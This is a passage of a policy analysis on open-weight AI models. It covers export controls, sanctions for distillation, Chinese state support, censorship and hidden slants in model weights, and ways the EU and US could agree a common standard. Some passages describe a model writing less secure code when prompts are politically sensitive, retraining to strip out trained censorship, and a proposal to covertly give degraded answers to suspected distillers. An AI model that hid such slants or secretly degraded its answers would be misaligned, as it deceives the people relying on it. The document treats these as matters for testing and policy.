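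An August 2026 article in Just Security accepts that export controls still impose costs and delays in chipmaking equipment, but argues that they can no longer determine who leads in AI, partly because open releases spread innovation so widely. For a drafter, a delay can be worth having even if it doesn't change who leads, because defenders can use the time to repair software.

Open release also weakens chip controls. A Chinese company that keeps its model closed needs chips to serve every customer. If it publishes the weights, American and European hosts can serve those customers on chips that the controls don't restrict. A shortage of chips may encourage some developers to publish their weights.

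### Sanctions for distillation

The House committees want to penalise companies that distil American models without permission. One option is to add them to the Entity List, which would cut them off from American chips and software. Treasury sanctions could go further by freezing a company's assets in the US and barring Americans from doing business with it. If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, American cloud companies could no longer share revenue with it. They might still be able to run weights they had already downloaded, because the emergency-powers law behind such sanctions exempts informational materials.

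Proving distillation would be difficult, because an ordinary business customer may also send a model many questions. The best evidence is in the account records of the company whose model was copied, and that company competes with the accused. Before imposing a penalty, governments could require the company to show those records to CAISI or the AI Office, and could let the accused reply.

Sanctions would also come too late to affect the model that prompted them, since its weights would stay public. They could deter future copying by a company that needs American suppliers or customers. Z.ai has less to lose because it is already on the Entity List.

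### The effect on allies

Many Europeans saw the June shutdown as a "kill switch" aimed at them. Christakis collects reactions from French politicians who usually disagree. Jordan Bardella urged support for Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." A European Commission spokesman said the episode further illustrated the need for technological sovereignty.

Christakis argues that Washington was not targeting Europe. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users, and Americans lost access too. He thinks the directive singled out foreigners because export law is written that way. He still criticises the result, since a ban by nationality stops a French expert who defends a hospital but not an American criminal. His account of Washington's motives is persuasive, but a hospital choosing a supplier has to plan for losing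 access whatever the motive.

Open models protect against that loss because no government can switch off a downloaded copy. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the directive and marketed it as a model without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Both models must already have been in preparation, so the directive is a better explanation for how Z.ai marketed its model than for why either model was built.

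Former American officials expected the directive to have a lasting effect. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, Saif Khan, who had advised the commerce secretary, predicted that much of the world would, "at least on the margin", prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier models. The same article reports that 35 countries had just signed an American declaration on AI, and that an official from the United Arab Emirates thought it was too early to judge the directive's effect.

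Khan's prediction has precedents. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran US export administration, recalls that strict American controls on satellites, encryption and night-vision equipment encouraged buyers to look elsewhere and other countries to develop alternatives. But he also argues that loose controls let rivals obtain dangerous technology, and he sees no clear way out of the dilemma.

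A transatlantic standard is under strain because the US would be asking the EU to help restrict the most capable open models, most of them Chinese. Europe could fall back on those same models if another US directive cut off its access to closed ones. The EU has good reason to ask for something in return, most obviously rules on how the US may cut off that access. The US could promise to inform European authorities at the same time as the developer, share the evidence with their testers, and state what the developer must do to have the restriction lifted.

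The US could also agree to restrict access based on risk instead of nationality. The exemption of 26 June moved in that direction by covering the foreign employees of trusted organisations. But the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 that day were American, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its international partners. Under a fair agreement, a European bank that had passed the same checks as an American one would regain access on the same day.

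## Competing with state-backed developers

A European bank that loses access to an American closed model can download a Chinese one for free. This limits what rules alone can do, because many customers would choose a cheap and capable model that doesn't meet a transatlantic standard over a weaker one that does. The chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China believe that Beijing deliberately created this situation and that state money keeps the models cheap, but the evidence supports only part of that account.

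### What the state provides

The State Council, China's cabinet, sets the direction for open AI development, but no known document orders a company to publish a particular model. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, traces official support for open AI platforms from a 2017 development plan to the State Council's "AI+" initiative of August 2025. The House chairs quote a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence".

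Much of the money comes through government guidance funds, which invest state capital in industries Beijing wants to build up. Wang, in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, puts their commitments at 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) by the end of 2024. That total covers two decades and many industries, and includes money promised as well as money paid, so it is a poor measure of support for AI models. Two newer funds are more relevant. The government set up a 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) fund for young AI companies in January 2025 and, less than a year later, a 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) venture fund for AI and other priority technologies.

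MERICS (2025), a German research institute that studies China, found that the heaviest Chinese state support goes to chips and that AI models receive less direct help. The state's semiconductor fund raised 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) in its 2024 round alone.

The state also owns shares in some developers. *Built and Owned* (2026), a report by WireScreen, which sells ownership data, found that 18 government bodies together hold 18.1% of Moonshot's operating company in Beijing. They invested through funds, so none of them appears on the company's share register. The largest holder among them is the national pension fund, which has 7.4% and may simply want a good return. Moonshot's founder holds 51.8%.

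Government bodies own 4.9% of Z.ai, and Tsinghua University owns another 3.5%. The state owns only 0.28% of DeepSeek, but the national AI fund that holds this stake is reportedly the only outside investor with a vote. Most of these percentages are for the Chinese operating company, not any holding company abroad, so the state's share of a whole group may differ.

Beijing can control a company without owning shares in it. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China.

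Subsidised computing is the last main form of support. According to Luong, the provinces of Gansu and Guizhou and the region of Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half, and the government also pays part of what users spend on models. Electricity usually costs much less than the chips it powers, so halving the bill reduces the total cost of computing by far less than half. Data centres in those regions were running at only 20% to 30% of capacity anyway.

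American companies still spend far more on AI than Chinese ones. Luong cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while China's main cloud companies invested less than $40 billion, or $98 billion by a broader count. The 60 billion yuan AI fund equals about 2% of the American figure. Chinese developers lead in open models despite having less money, mainly because the richest American developers keep their best models closed.

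### The companies' own reasons for openness

Chinese developers also publish models because it brings them customers. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) quote Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, whose flagship model was closed in 2024. Li said the company had learned from DeepSeek-R1 that it could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from its API. He also thought that a Chinese company had to be open to enter the American market, where "people just don't accept your API".

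Other Chinese companies have decided differently. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba has published most of its Qwen models but held back Qwen 3 Max, and Chinese media reported that its engineers wanted full releases while managers wanted API revenue. Baidu championed closed models until June 2025 and then published its Ernie 4.5 models. If Beijing were ordering companies to publish, their choices would probably be more alike.

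Beijing still has good reasons to encourage openness. Ministries, banks and the army can run an open model offline on secret data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off. In July 2026 a tender for a military cyber training centre required DeepSeek's model, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Openness also helps Chinese chipmakers, who can adapt their hardware to a model once they have its weights.

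The low prices have mixed causes too. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, and the price war that followed cut API prices by more than 90%. Xi Jinping has called for an end to "disorderly" price competition. But Wang doubts the state will act firmly, because cheap models spread AI through the economy and overcapacity pushes companies to find customers abroad, as happened with electric cars. State money probably helped create the glut, even if officials did not set the prices.

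The House chairs cite researchers at a state academy who described a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". This is better evidence of what some advisers hope for than of what the companies intend. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) concludes that state support is a substantial cause of China's success with open models but not the only one. That reading is more convincing, and it means that removing the subsidies would not necessarily end the releases, since the companies would still have commercial reasons to make them.

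### How widely people use Chinese models

Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Wang puts the Chinese share at about 41% in March 2026. The House committees give the same percentage for a whole year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Luong says Chinese models overtook American ones in August 2025, while Wang says this happened in March 2026. The rise is clear, but any quoted share should come with its period and method.

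Chinese models are also a popular base for other models. In September 2025, 63% of new derivative models on Hugging Face were built on Chinese ones, and Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 100,000 derivatives. In February 2026, Chinese models processed more text than American ones for the first time on the marketplace OpenRouter.

None of these figures measures the models' total use. Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files, so a server that fetches the same model every night adds a download each time, while a company that serves a million customers from one downloaded copy adds only one. Small models get many downloads because they run on ordinary machines, and the most downloaded model in late 2025 was a small ByteDance model that writes captions for videos. Counts of derivatives include experiments that nobody uses. OpenRouter's figures leave out everyone who runs a model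 privately or buys directly from a developer, and the service probably attracts customers who compare prices.

The House committees' case studies give a better idea of actual use. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model in its coding tool Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot. The public found out only when an independent developer identified the base model.

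DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families with computing and running costs of at least $5,000 each. The total could be as little as $125,000, so the number of families is weak evidence of heavy dependence. DoorDash said that replacing one of the models could take six months because it is part of a larger system, but that the company could move most other uses almost immediately.

Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer, so spending data would miss their use of Chinese models. A widely repeated estimate that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models is no substitute, because it was a rough guess by one partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

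There is less evidence from outside the United States and China. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen, and Cheung and Wang report fast uptake in Africa and Latin America. A survey of large companies and public agencies would be more useful than another download count, because it could show which models they run, for which tasks, and how long it would take to replace them.

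### How a popular model could carry norms

Pan and Verhage feared that censorship would spread with DeepSeek's models. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor quoted by Cheung and Wang, hopes for a broader effect, arguing that countries that receive strong open models will naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules".

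How much a model can carry depends on who runs it and whether they change it.

| Possible influence | Through the developer's API | Unchanged copy on the user's servers | Retrained copy on the user's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's filters and monitoring | Full effect | None | None |
| Refusals and slants learned in training | Full effect | Full effect | Whatever the retraining misses |
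| Software built around the model | Usually easy to replace | Harder to replace | Hardest to replace |
| Contract or licence terms | Apply | Apply | Usually still apply |

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", so developers have to control their models' answers about politics. They can do this with a separate filter, which isn't included when someone downloads the weights, or through training, whose effects are part of the weights.

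Users can remove much of the trained censorship. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained on about 40,000 prompts to answer questions the original avoided. Perplexity reported that the model reasoned as well as before. Most companies have no reason to retrain a model this way. If Airbnb retrains Qwen on support calls, the model will learn about refunds and lost keys, but its answers about Taiwan will probably stay the same. A school that uses the same model to teach history might notice the remaining censorship, though a guest asking about a refund would not.

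Effects that nobody thinks to test for are harder to remove. For example, CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive subjects. A company checking the model for censorship would ask it about Tiananmen Square rather than test the security of its code. A joint standard could include tests with pairs of prompts that differ only in a political detail. Testers should also run them on American and European models, which have slants of their own.

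Software and licences may have a longer-lasting effect than censorship. Once engineers have adapted their data, tools and chips to a model family, the next version of that family is the easiest upgrade. DoorDash's six-month estimate shows that this can matter, though its other answers suggest that most uses are not tied to one supplier. A licence usually covers modified versions too, so someone who retrains Kimi K3 still has to follow Moonshot's terms on hosting and displaying the name.

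Even so, using a model does not necessarily lead people to adopt a government's rules. Cursor's customers did not know about Composer 2's origin, so they could hardly have absorbed Chinese norms from it. Institutions are more likely than models to spread rules. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which promises to help developing countries with AI. Free models may make such an organisation attractive, and its meetings give Beijing a place to propose standards.

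Open release is the norm that Chinese developers have spread most successfully. Meinhardt and colleagues found that the success of freely licensed models pressured competitors to publish theirs too. Developers in Brazil or Kenya now expect strong models to be free to download, and a standard that required them to wait for permission would have to overcome that expectation.

### The distillation allegations

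American officials say that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to American models. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of large-scale distillation. The agencies wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, in violation of the American companies' terms of use. They judged that distillation is the core of the six companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

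If that is right, Chinese prices are low partly because someone else paid for the research. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the distilled data. DeepSeek has acknowledged that the figure also leaves out salaries and failed experiments.

The public evidence has gaps. The agencies list models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, before several of the listed models existed, and two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after mid-2025. DeepSeek released later versions of both R1 and V3, which could explain some of the mismatch. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released under a permissive licence, so Moonshot could train on its outputs without unauthorised access to OpenAI's systems.

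Moonshot could have used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, as has been claimed, but it would have had to work quickly. Because of the shutdown in June, Moonshot would have had less than three weeks of ordinary access before K3 went online on 16 July. That is enough time to collect examples for the last stage of training, but not to build a model from scratch.

The amount of data can support either side. *China's AI Policies*, a draft comparison of Chinese and American policy, objects that the accusers' own figures show only modest access to the models in question, particularly by DeepSeek. A billion tokens is less than 0.01% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. However, quality matters more than quantity in post-training, and a small set of well-worked solutions can teach a model a great deal. Distillation probably saved these companies time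 and money, but the public evidence doesn't show that it was the core of their work.

The agencies advise American developers to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The last measure is risky because a wrongly suspected customer, which could be a hospital or a bank, would receive worse answers without knowing it. Blocking the account and offering an appeal would be safer.

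The House chairs also want to examine American firms that sell labelled training data to Chinese laboratories. Press reports put this trade at about $500 million a year. Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has already rejected the idea of sanctions.

Preventing distillation is hard to reconcile with the wish for more American open models. A developer can limit how many questions a rival asks a closed model, but not how many it asks a model it has downloaded. An American laboratory that publishes a model has to accept that Moonshot will learn from it. Publishing a model that is already six months old, as the Manhattan Institute's proposal would allow, makes this less harmful to the laboratory.

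### Stricter licences and limits from Beijing

Chinese developers have both loosened and tightened their licences. In 2024 Alibaba limited some Qwen 2.5 models to research, and DeepSeek restricted large-scale commercial use of V3. In 2025 both companies moved to standard permissive licences for Qwen3 and R1. Moonshot's K3 licence of July 2026 moved back towards restriction by setting separate terms for large hosts. The House chairs see it as a sign that Chinese developers have begun to charge for the dependence they created. But Z.ai still used the MIT licence for GLM-5.2 in June, so this is not yet a general pattern.

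Users can keep running models they have already downloaded, even if later versions come with worse terms, but they risk falling behind. A coding company that stayed with a model from early 2026 would soon lose customers to rivals with a newer one, so it might accept terms it would once have refused.

Beijing could also stop future releases. In mid-2026 the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies to discuss limits on overseas access to the most advanced models, both closed and open. The Straits Times reported that the limits might cover only future models and that it was unclear whether they would take effect.

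Chinese scholars had already suggested how such limits could work. At a roundtable in May 2026, convened by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers would file a simple notice for basic open-source technology, pass a security assessment for frontier technology, and in principle keep the most sensitive technology closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban the release of weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. These ideas resemble the tiered release that Özcan and colleagues propose.

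The first official draft was much more lenient towards open models. On 16 October 2026 the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to Xinhua, companies that publish AI technology as open source would receive automatic licences, and the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain or use through an API or an app. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that exporters had to register certain transfers from 16 October, while the public consultation ran until 15 November. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro after the registration rule took effect, so the rule evidently did not stop the strongest Chinese release.

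China's draft export controls could hinder the open release of models that are good at hacking. They would ban the export of technology for generating and altering malicious code with AI, and restrict the export of technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. A general model such as GLM-5.3 can write attack code, but officials may not regard the whole model as malicious-code technology. If they did, China would have a stricter rule on publishing such models than either the US or the EU.

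Western governments have less influence over these decisions than over sales. Wang suggests limiting Chinese companies' access to Western markets, since those companies need customers abroad. This could reduce Moonshot's income from APIs and hosting agreements, leaving it less money for future models. It would not stop free downloads, and it could lead Chinese developers to close their models or look for customers elsewhere.

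### American alternatives

The American position is better than its 15-point gap to Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, scores 31 on the November ranking, four points behind the second-best Chinese developer, Tencent, and one behind Z.ai. A company that wants a capable model but doesn't need the best one nearly has an American option. Reflection and Nvidia are much further behind, at 18 and 14. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) also finds that open models from Meta, Google and Nvidia trail Chinese ones in coding and in working as agents.

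The House committees reviewed a ranking less favorable to the United States, in which the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese models. That ranking may be older, or may list every model separately instead of one per developer. Rankings can also change within weeks, so a government that funds open models should look at performance over a year or more.

Price comparisons usually set Chinese open models against American closed ones, so they don't show whether an American open model could compete. In January 2026, for example, Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although both scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time.

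American open models could probably compete with state-backed Chinese ones. When Airbnb runs Qwen on American servers, it pays American prices for chips and electricity, without Chinese subsidies. An American open model that needed the same amount of computing for each answer would cost Airbnb the same to run. But Chinese subsidies help to pay for training and cheap APIs, so American developers need a way to recover their training costs. Government purchasing and access to federal computers, which Hedlin and the House chairs recommend, could cover part of those costs.

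American developers also have to convince customers that they will keep releasing open models. Meta was the main American source of open models until it kept its newest model closed, and companies that had built on Llama then needed a new supplier. A hospital or a bank may be better off with a slightly weaker model if it can count on a successor being released.

### European alternatives

Europe's best entry on the November ranking, Mistral Large 4, is five points behind the best American open model. Mistral can offer Europeans a contract under European law and help running the model on their own machines, and some customers will accept lower performance in return. It is also Europe's best-funded model developer. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, most of it from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML.

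Public projects have had far less. OpenEuroLLM, a group of about 20 European universities, companies and computing centres that began work in 2025, has a budget of €37.4 million, of which the EU pays €20.6 million. It aims to build a family of open models for all the EU's official languages. At $2 per chip-hour, the 12 million chip-hours estimated earlier for Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost $24 million. One training run of that size would use roughly half the project's budget, before paying for researchers, data or failed experiments.

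Money for computing is not the only obstacle. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre published Apertus, whose largest version has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is almost twice the estimate for DeepSeek-V3, yet Apertus was clearly weaker on general benchmarks. DeepSeek had a more efficient design and more experience with post-training. The Swiss team also published its data and code and left out material whose owners had objected to its use. Europe has reason to value those choices, but they make it harder to catch up with developers who choose differently.

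Public purchasing could greatly increase funding for open European AI. The EU spends an estimated €264 billion on IT each year, according to the Commission's June 2026 open source strategy. If 1% of that went to open European AI, it would provide €2.6 billion, about 70 times OpenEuroLLM's entire budget. But much of the spending is private, and no law yet directs it towards open models.

The Commission prefers European models when they are available, as its praise for Mistral and its proposed purchasing rules show. The American shutdown of Fable 5 strengthened that preference. The shutdown is a weaker argument against American open models than against closed ones, because Washington can't switch off a copy in a French data centre. But the US could restrict later versions, and a company can decide on its own to exclude Europeans, as Meta did with Llama 4.

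European businesses are likely to care less than the Commission about where a model comes from. Many will choose the cheapest one that does the job, which at present is often Chinese. An American model would appeal more to both groups if its licence covered EU users permanently and let them modify it, and if it came with enough documentation for a European company to maintain it. A government that buys open models could put those three conditions in its tenders, and Mistral and Thinking Machines could then compete on the same terms.

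## Negotiating an agreement between the EU and the US

A government can fund alternatives to Chinese models on its own, but a common standard needs at least one partner. The EU and the US could agree on one through a treaty, a political declaration, mutual acceptance of safety reports, a technical standards body or an arrangement for joint testing. These options differ mainly in how many people have to approve them and how much of the agreement would survive if a later government withdrew its support.

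### Five forms of agreement

| Form | Who approves it in the EU | Who approves it in the US | How long a comparable agreement took | If one side withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The Council of member states, usually the European Parliament, and sometimes every national parliament | Two-thirds of the Senate | Legal assistance in criminal cases: signed in June 2003, in force in February 2010 | Duties end after a notice period |
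| Political declaration | The Commission, with the Council's agreement | The president or a cabinet secretary | The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers: May to October 2023 | No formal effect |
| Mutual recognition of safety reports | The Council, usually with the Parliament's consent | The administration, if its agencies may accept foreign reports | Product checks: talks from 1994, signed in 1998, medicines chapter fully working in 2019 | Recognition ends after a notice period |
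| Technical standard | European standards bodies, then the Commission | NIST or private standards bodies | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework: January 2021 to January 2023 | The text stays in use, but one government stops relying on it |
| Joint testing | The AI Office | CAISI | British and American institutes: agreement in April 2024, first joint results that November | Earlier results remain and new tests stop |

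A treaty would bind later governments most firmly, but American presidents have left several treaties without asking the Senate. The EU-US legal assistance agreement took more than six years to enter into force after signature, longer than ChatGPT has been available. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, spent about two years drafting a convention on AI that both the EU and the US signed in September 2024. The convention sets no test for releasing model weights, and there is no public sign that the US has moved to ratify it. A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but can then promise only what existing law allows. For open models, that mostly means voluntary testing and rules for government purchasing.

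Ministers can finish a declaration in months because it commits them to little. Governments also face few consequences if they decline to sign one, as the US and Britain did at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

Mutual recognition would save developers the most work, since one report would serve both markets. But it needs comparable duties on each side, and no federal law requires an American developer to write a safety report. Even under the medicines chapter, where both sides already inspected factories under detailed laws, they took about two decades to fully accept each other's inspections. A court can also end such an arrangement when both sides want to keep it. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two successive schemes for transferring personal data to the US, in 2015 and 2020.

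An agreement is most likely to survive an election if it takes the form of a technical standard, because companies that have written the standard into their contracts have little reason to stop using it. But standards can take a long time to write. In May 2023 the Commission asked European standards bodies to produce standards supporting the AI Act by April 2025, and they missed the deadline.

Joint testing can start soonest, because the AI Office and CAISI could download the same open model now, run the same tests and compare results without approval from its developer or a parliament. This would impose no duty on anyone, but it would produce the shared methods that a technical standard needs. The EU and the US would do best to start with joint testing and a short declaration that gives it political backing, then turn the methods into a standard once both sides trust them.

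### What the Trade and Technology Council produced

The EU and the US have tried to reach agreement before. In 2021 they set up the Trade and Technology Council, where senior officials met regularly to discuss trade, chips, data and AI. Its most concrete product on AI was a glossary of agreed definitions. Experts published the first edition, with 65 terms, in May 2023 and the second, with 78, in April 2024.

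Nobody had to use the shared definitions, and the EU adopted the AI Act, with its own definitions, a few weeks after the second edition. The German Marshall Fund, an American foundation focused on transatlantic relations, treated the Act and President Biden's now-revoked executive order as the two sides' main regulatory efforts, and credited the council with advancing coordination between them. The council has held no known ministerial meeting since April 2024.

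The council's other AI project, a voluntary code of conduct for developers begun in May 2023, lasted longer because the G7 took up the idea in its Hiroshima process, which continues today. A new agreement should likewise give the work to bodies that will carry on if the officials who signed it stop meeting.

### The dispute over EU digital rules

The US government regards several EU digital laws as barriers to American companies. In August 2025 the two sides promised in a joint trade statement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", without agreeing which barriers those were. That December the Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million. The US Trade Representative then threatened to restrict European service companies and named Mistral, Europe's leading open developer, among them, although the dispute had little to do with open models. The State Department also barred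 Thierry Breton, a former commissioner behind the digital rules, from entering the US.

A clause that brings new fines for American companies would therefore probably fail. The Commission, for its part, has said repeatedly that its digital laws are not negotiable, and it could hardly suspend the AI Act for American developers while enforcing it against French ones. A standard that only describes tests and reports avoids both problems. The AI Office could treat it as one way of complying with the Act, and NIST could publish it as guidance.

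Pan, who co-wrote the 2025 proposal for a joint standard, is fairly hopeful about the politics. In *Allies and partners*, Scott and Pan (2026) see Europe and the US moving closer on regulation as European governments put growth first and delay parts of the AI Act. They want the US to write safety and security standards with its allies, and countries that test advanced models to share their results. They also warn that fear of an American "kill switch" is pushing allies towards digital sovereignty. Their brief came out on 1 June 2026, eleven days before Washington's directive against Anthropic provided a real example of what allies feared.

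### The G7 from May to November

The G7's digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May. Besides defining openness, they promised in their declaration, G7 (2026), to start talks with government testers and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, on making AI risk assessments comparable. They also expressed concern about the misuse of AI for malicious cyber activity and for developing chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. The US accepted that list, so the drafter of an EU-US agreement can take the dangerous fields from it without starting a new argument.

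The leaders met in Évian two and a half weeks later, just after the shutdown of Anthropic's models. DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026) reports that they discussed how to narrow the divide with Washington over access but did not agree on a joint declaration. At the close, Macron listed nine statements on subjects from cancer to drug trafficking, none of them devoted to AI (*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, 2026).

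The leaders did include some AI commitments in their other texts. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) quotes an agreement on "impartial evaluations and common standards in assessments methodologies" for AI models. According to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026), the leaders also asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability and jobs, and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models.

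Macron announced a more ambitious plan for a platform on which democracies would set common standards for frontier models and share information on security. He wanted to keep such models away from authoritarian regimes. That aim makes sense for closed American models but not for open ones, which are already available to every regime and mostly come from China. SecurityWeek reports that he wanted government agencies to cooperate first, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called at the same summit for an international forum to establish "globally accepted standards for testing".

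The follow-up has been slower and vaguer. Macron had expected ministers to finalise the work in September. That month Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was still talking to his counterparts about an AI safety organisation, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The G7's digital ministers, including the American side, met online on 20 October. According to 春夏冬's *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (2026), the result was a statement by the French chair, and a high-level group to coordinate the G7's work on frontier AI was only an option.

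The October statement still contains two useful points. The ministers discussed measures that developers could take before a model goes on the market, the stage that matters most for open models. They also favoured using existing bodies, including the international standards organisation ISO and the European organisations that would write a harmonised standard under the AI Act. The EU and the US could send a joint test to these bodies without waiting for a new institution.

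In November, leaders reaffirmed a common responsibility for AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all" in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). This aim leaves room for open models, which can be downloaded for free, but a developer can't derive a test from it.

France's G7 presidency runs until the end of the year, and the US takes over for 2027. The US could let the French plans lapse or adopt the parts that suit it, of which comparable testing is the most likely.

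### The Hiroshima reports and the testing network

In the Hiroshima reporting framework, developers answer a common set of questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. Nineteen organisations took part in the first round in April 2025, and 31 had answered the revised version by October 2026, which is decent growth for a voluntary scheme. Seven were Japanese in each round. But the developers describe their own conduct, and nobody repeats their tests. Developers could use the framework to publish the safety report required by a joint standard if the G7 added a section on open release, asking about tests of modified versions and the cost of removing safeguards.

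The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science works on the testing itself. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the US launched it under an earlier name in November 2024. In a first exercise, members tested an open model, Llama 3.1 405B, and learned that small differences in method could change the scores. Later exercises included AI agents. This work matters to an agreement because a shared threshold is meaningless if the EU and the US get different scores for the same model.

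The most useful recent results have come from pairs of members. Britain and the US assessed Kimi K3 together in July 2026. In October, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership that covers information on frontier risks, coordinated evaluations and technical standards, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Two institutes that trust each other can share sensitive findings more easily than ten can. The AI Office belongs to the network, so it could ask to join the next British-American assessment as a third tester, and the network could publish the method afterwards.

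### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain chairs the G20 in 2027 and wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should serve the public and be kept from bad actors.

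The second and third guardrails fit open models well, but the first and last do not, because nobody can control a copy that someone else runs privately. The British negotiators will have to say whether open release is compatible with the compact. If they don't, Moonshot and Nvidia could both sign up and carry on as before.

The compact is still a plan. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Britain presents itself as an honest broker. However, Britain has no AI law of its own to offer as a model. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the government wants the international agreement first. The obstacles include American reservations, Chinese ambitions,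 pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable, according to a Politico report relayed by the Greek news site Enikos.

The US has the most serious reservations. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump rejects global AI rules, even as Britain and the US build an AI defence partnership. The administration seems willing to work with close allies on security but not to accept rules from a large forum.

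A text that every G20 member accepted in September gives a better idea of what Washington will sign. In their statement (G20, 2026), innovation ministers meeting in North Carolina called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". They also agreed to advance "measurement science for AI" and said AI could help reduce duplicate testing. *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026), which accompanies the statement, favours existing sector rules, with new ones only where there are gaps, and supports international standards that specify a result and leave the method open.

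US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that all 20 members of the G20 had agreed to the principles, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). China was among them, although MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) notes that it objected to parts of a separate text by finance ministers. A drafter could present a common test for open models as measurement science and leave each government to decide what follows from a bad score. This would use language that Washington, Beijing and the EU have already approved.

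### A draft minimum standard

The following draft puts the proposals from earlier sections into six clauses.

1. Scope. The standard applies to any AI model whose weights the developer makes available for the public to download, under any licence and at any price. A long or open-ended list of approved recipients counts as the public.
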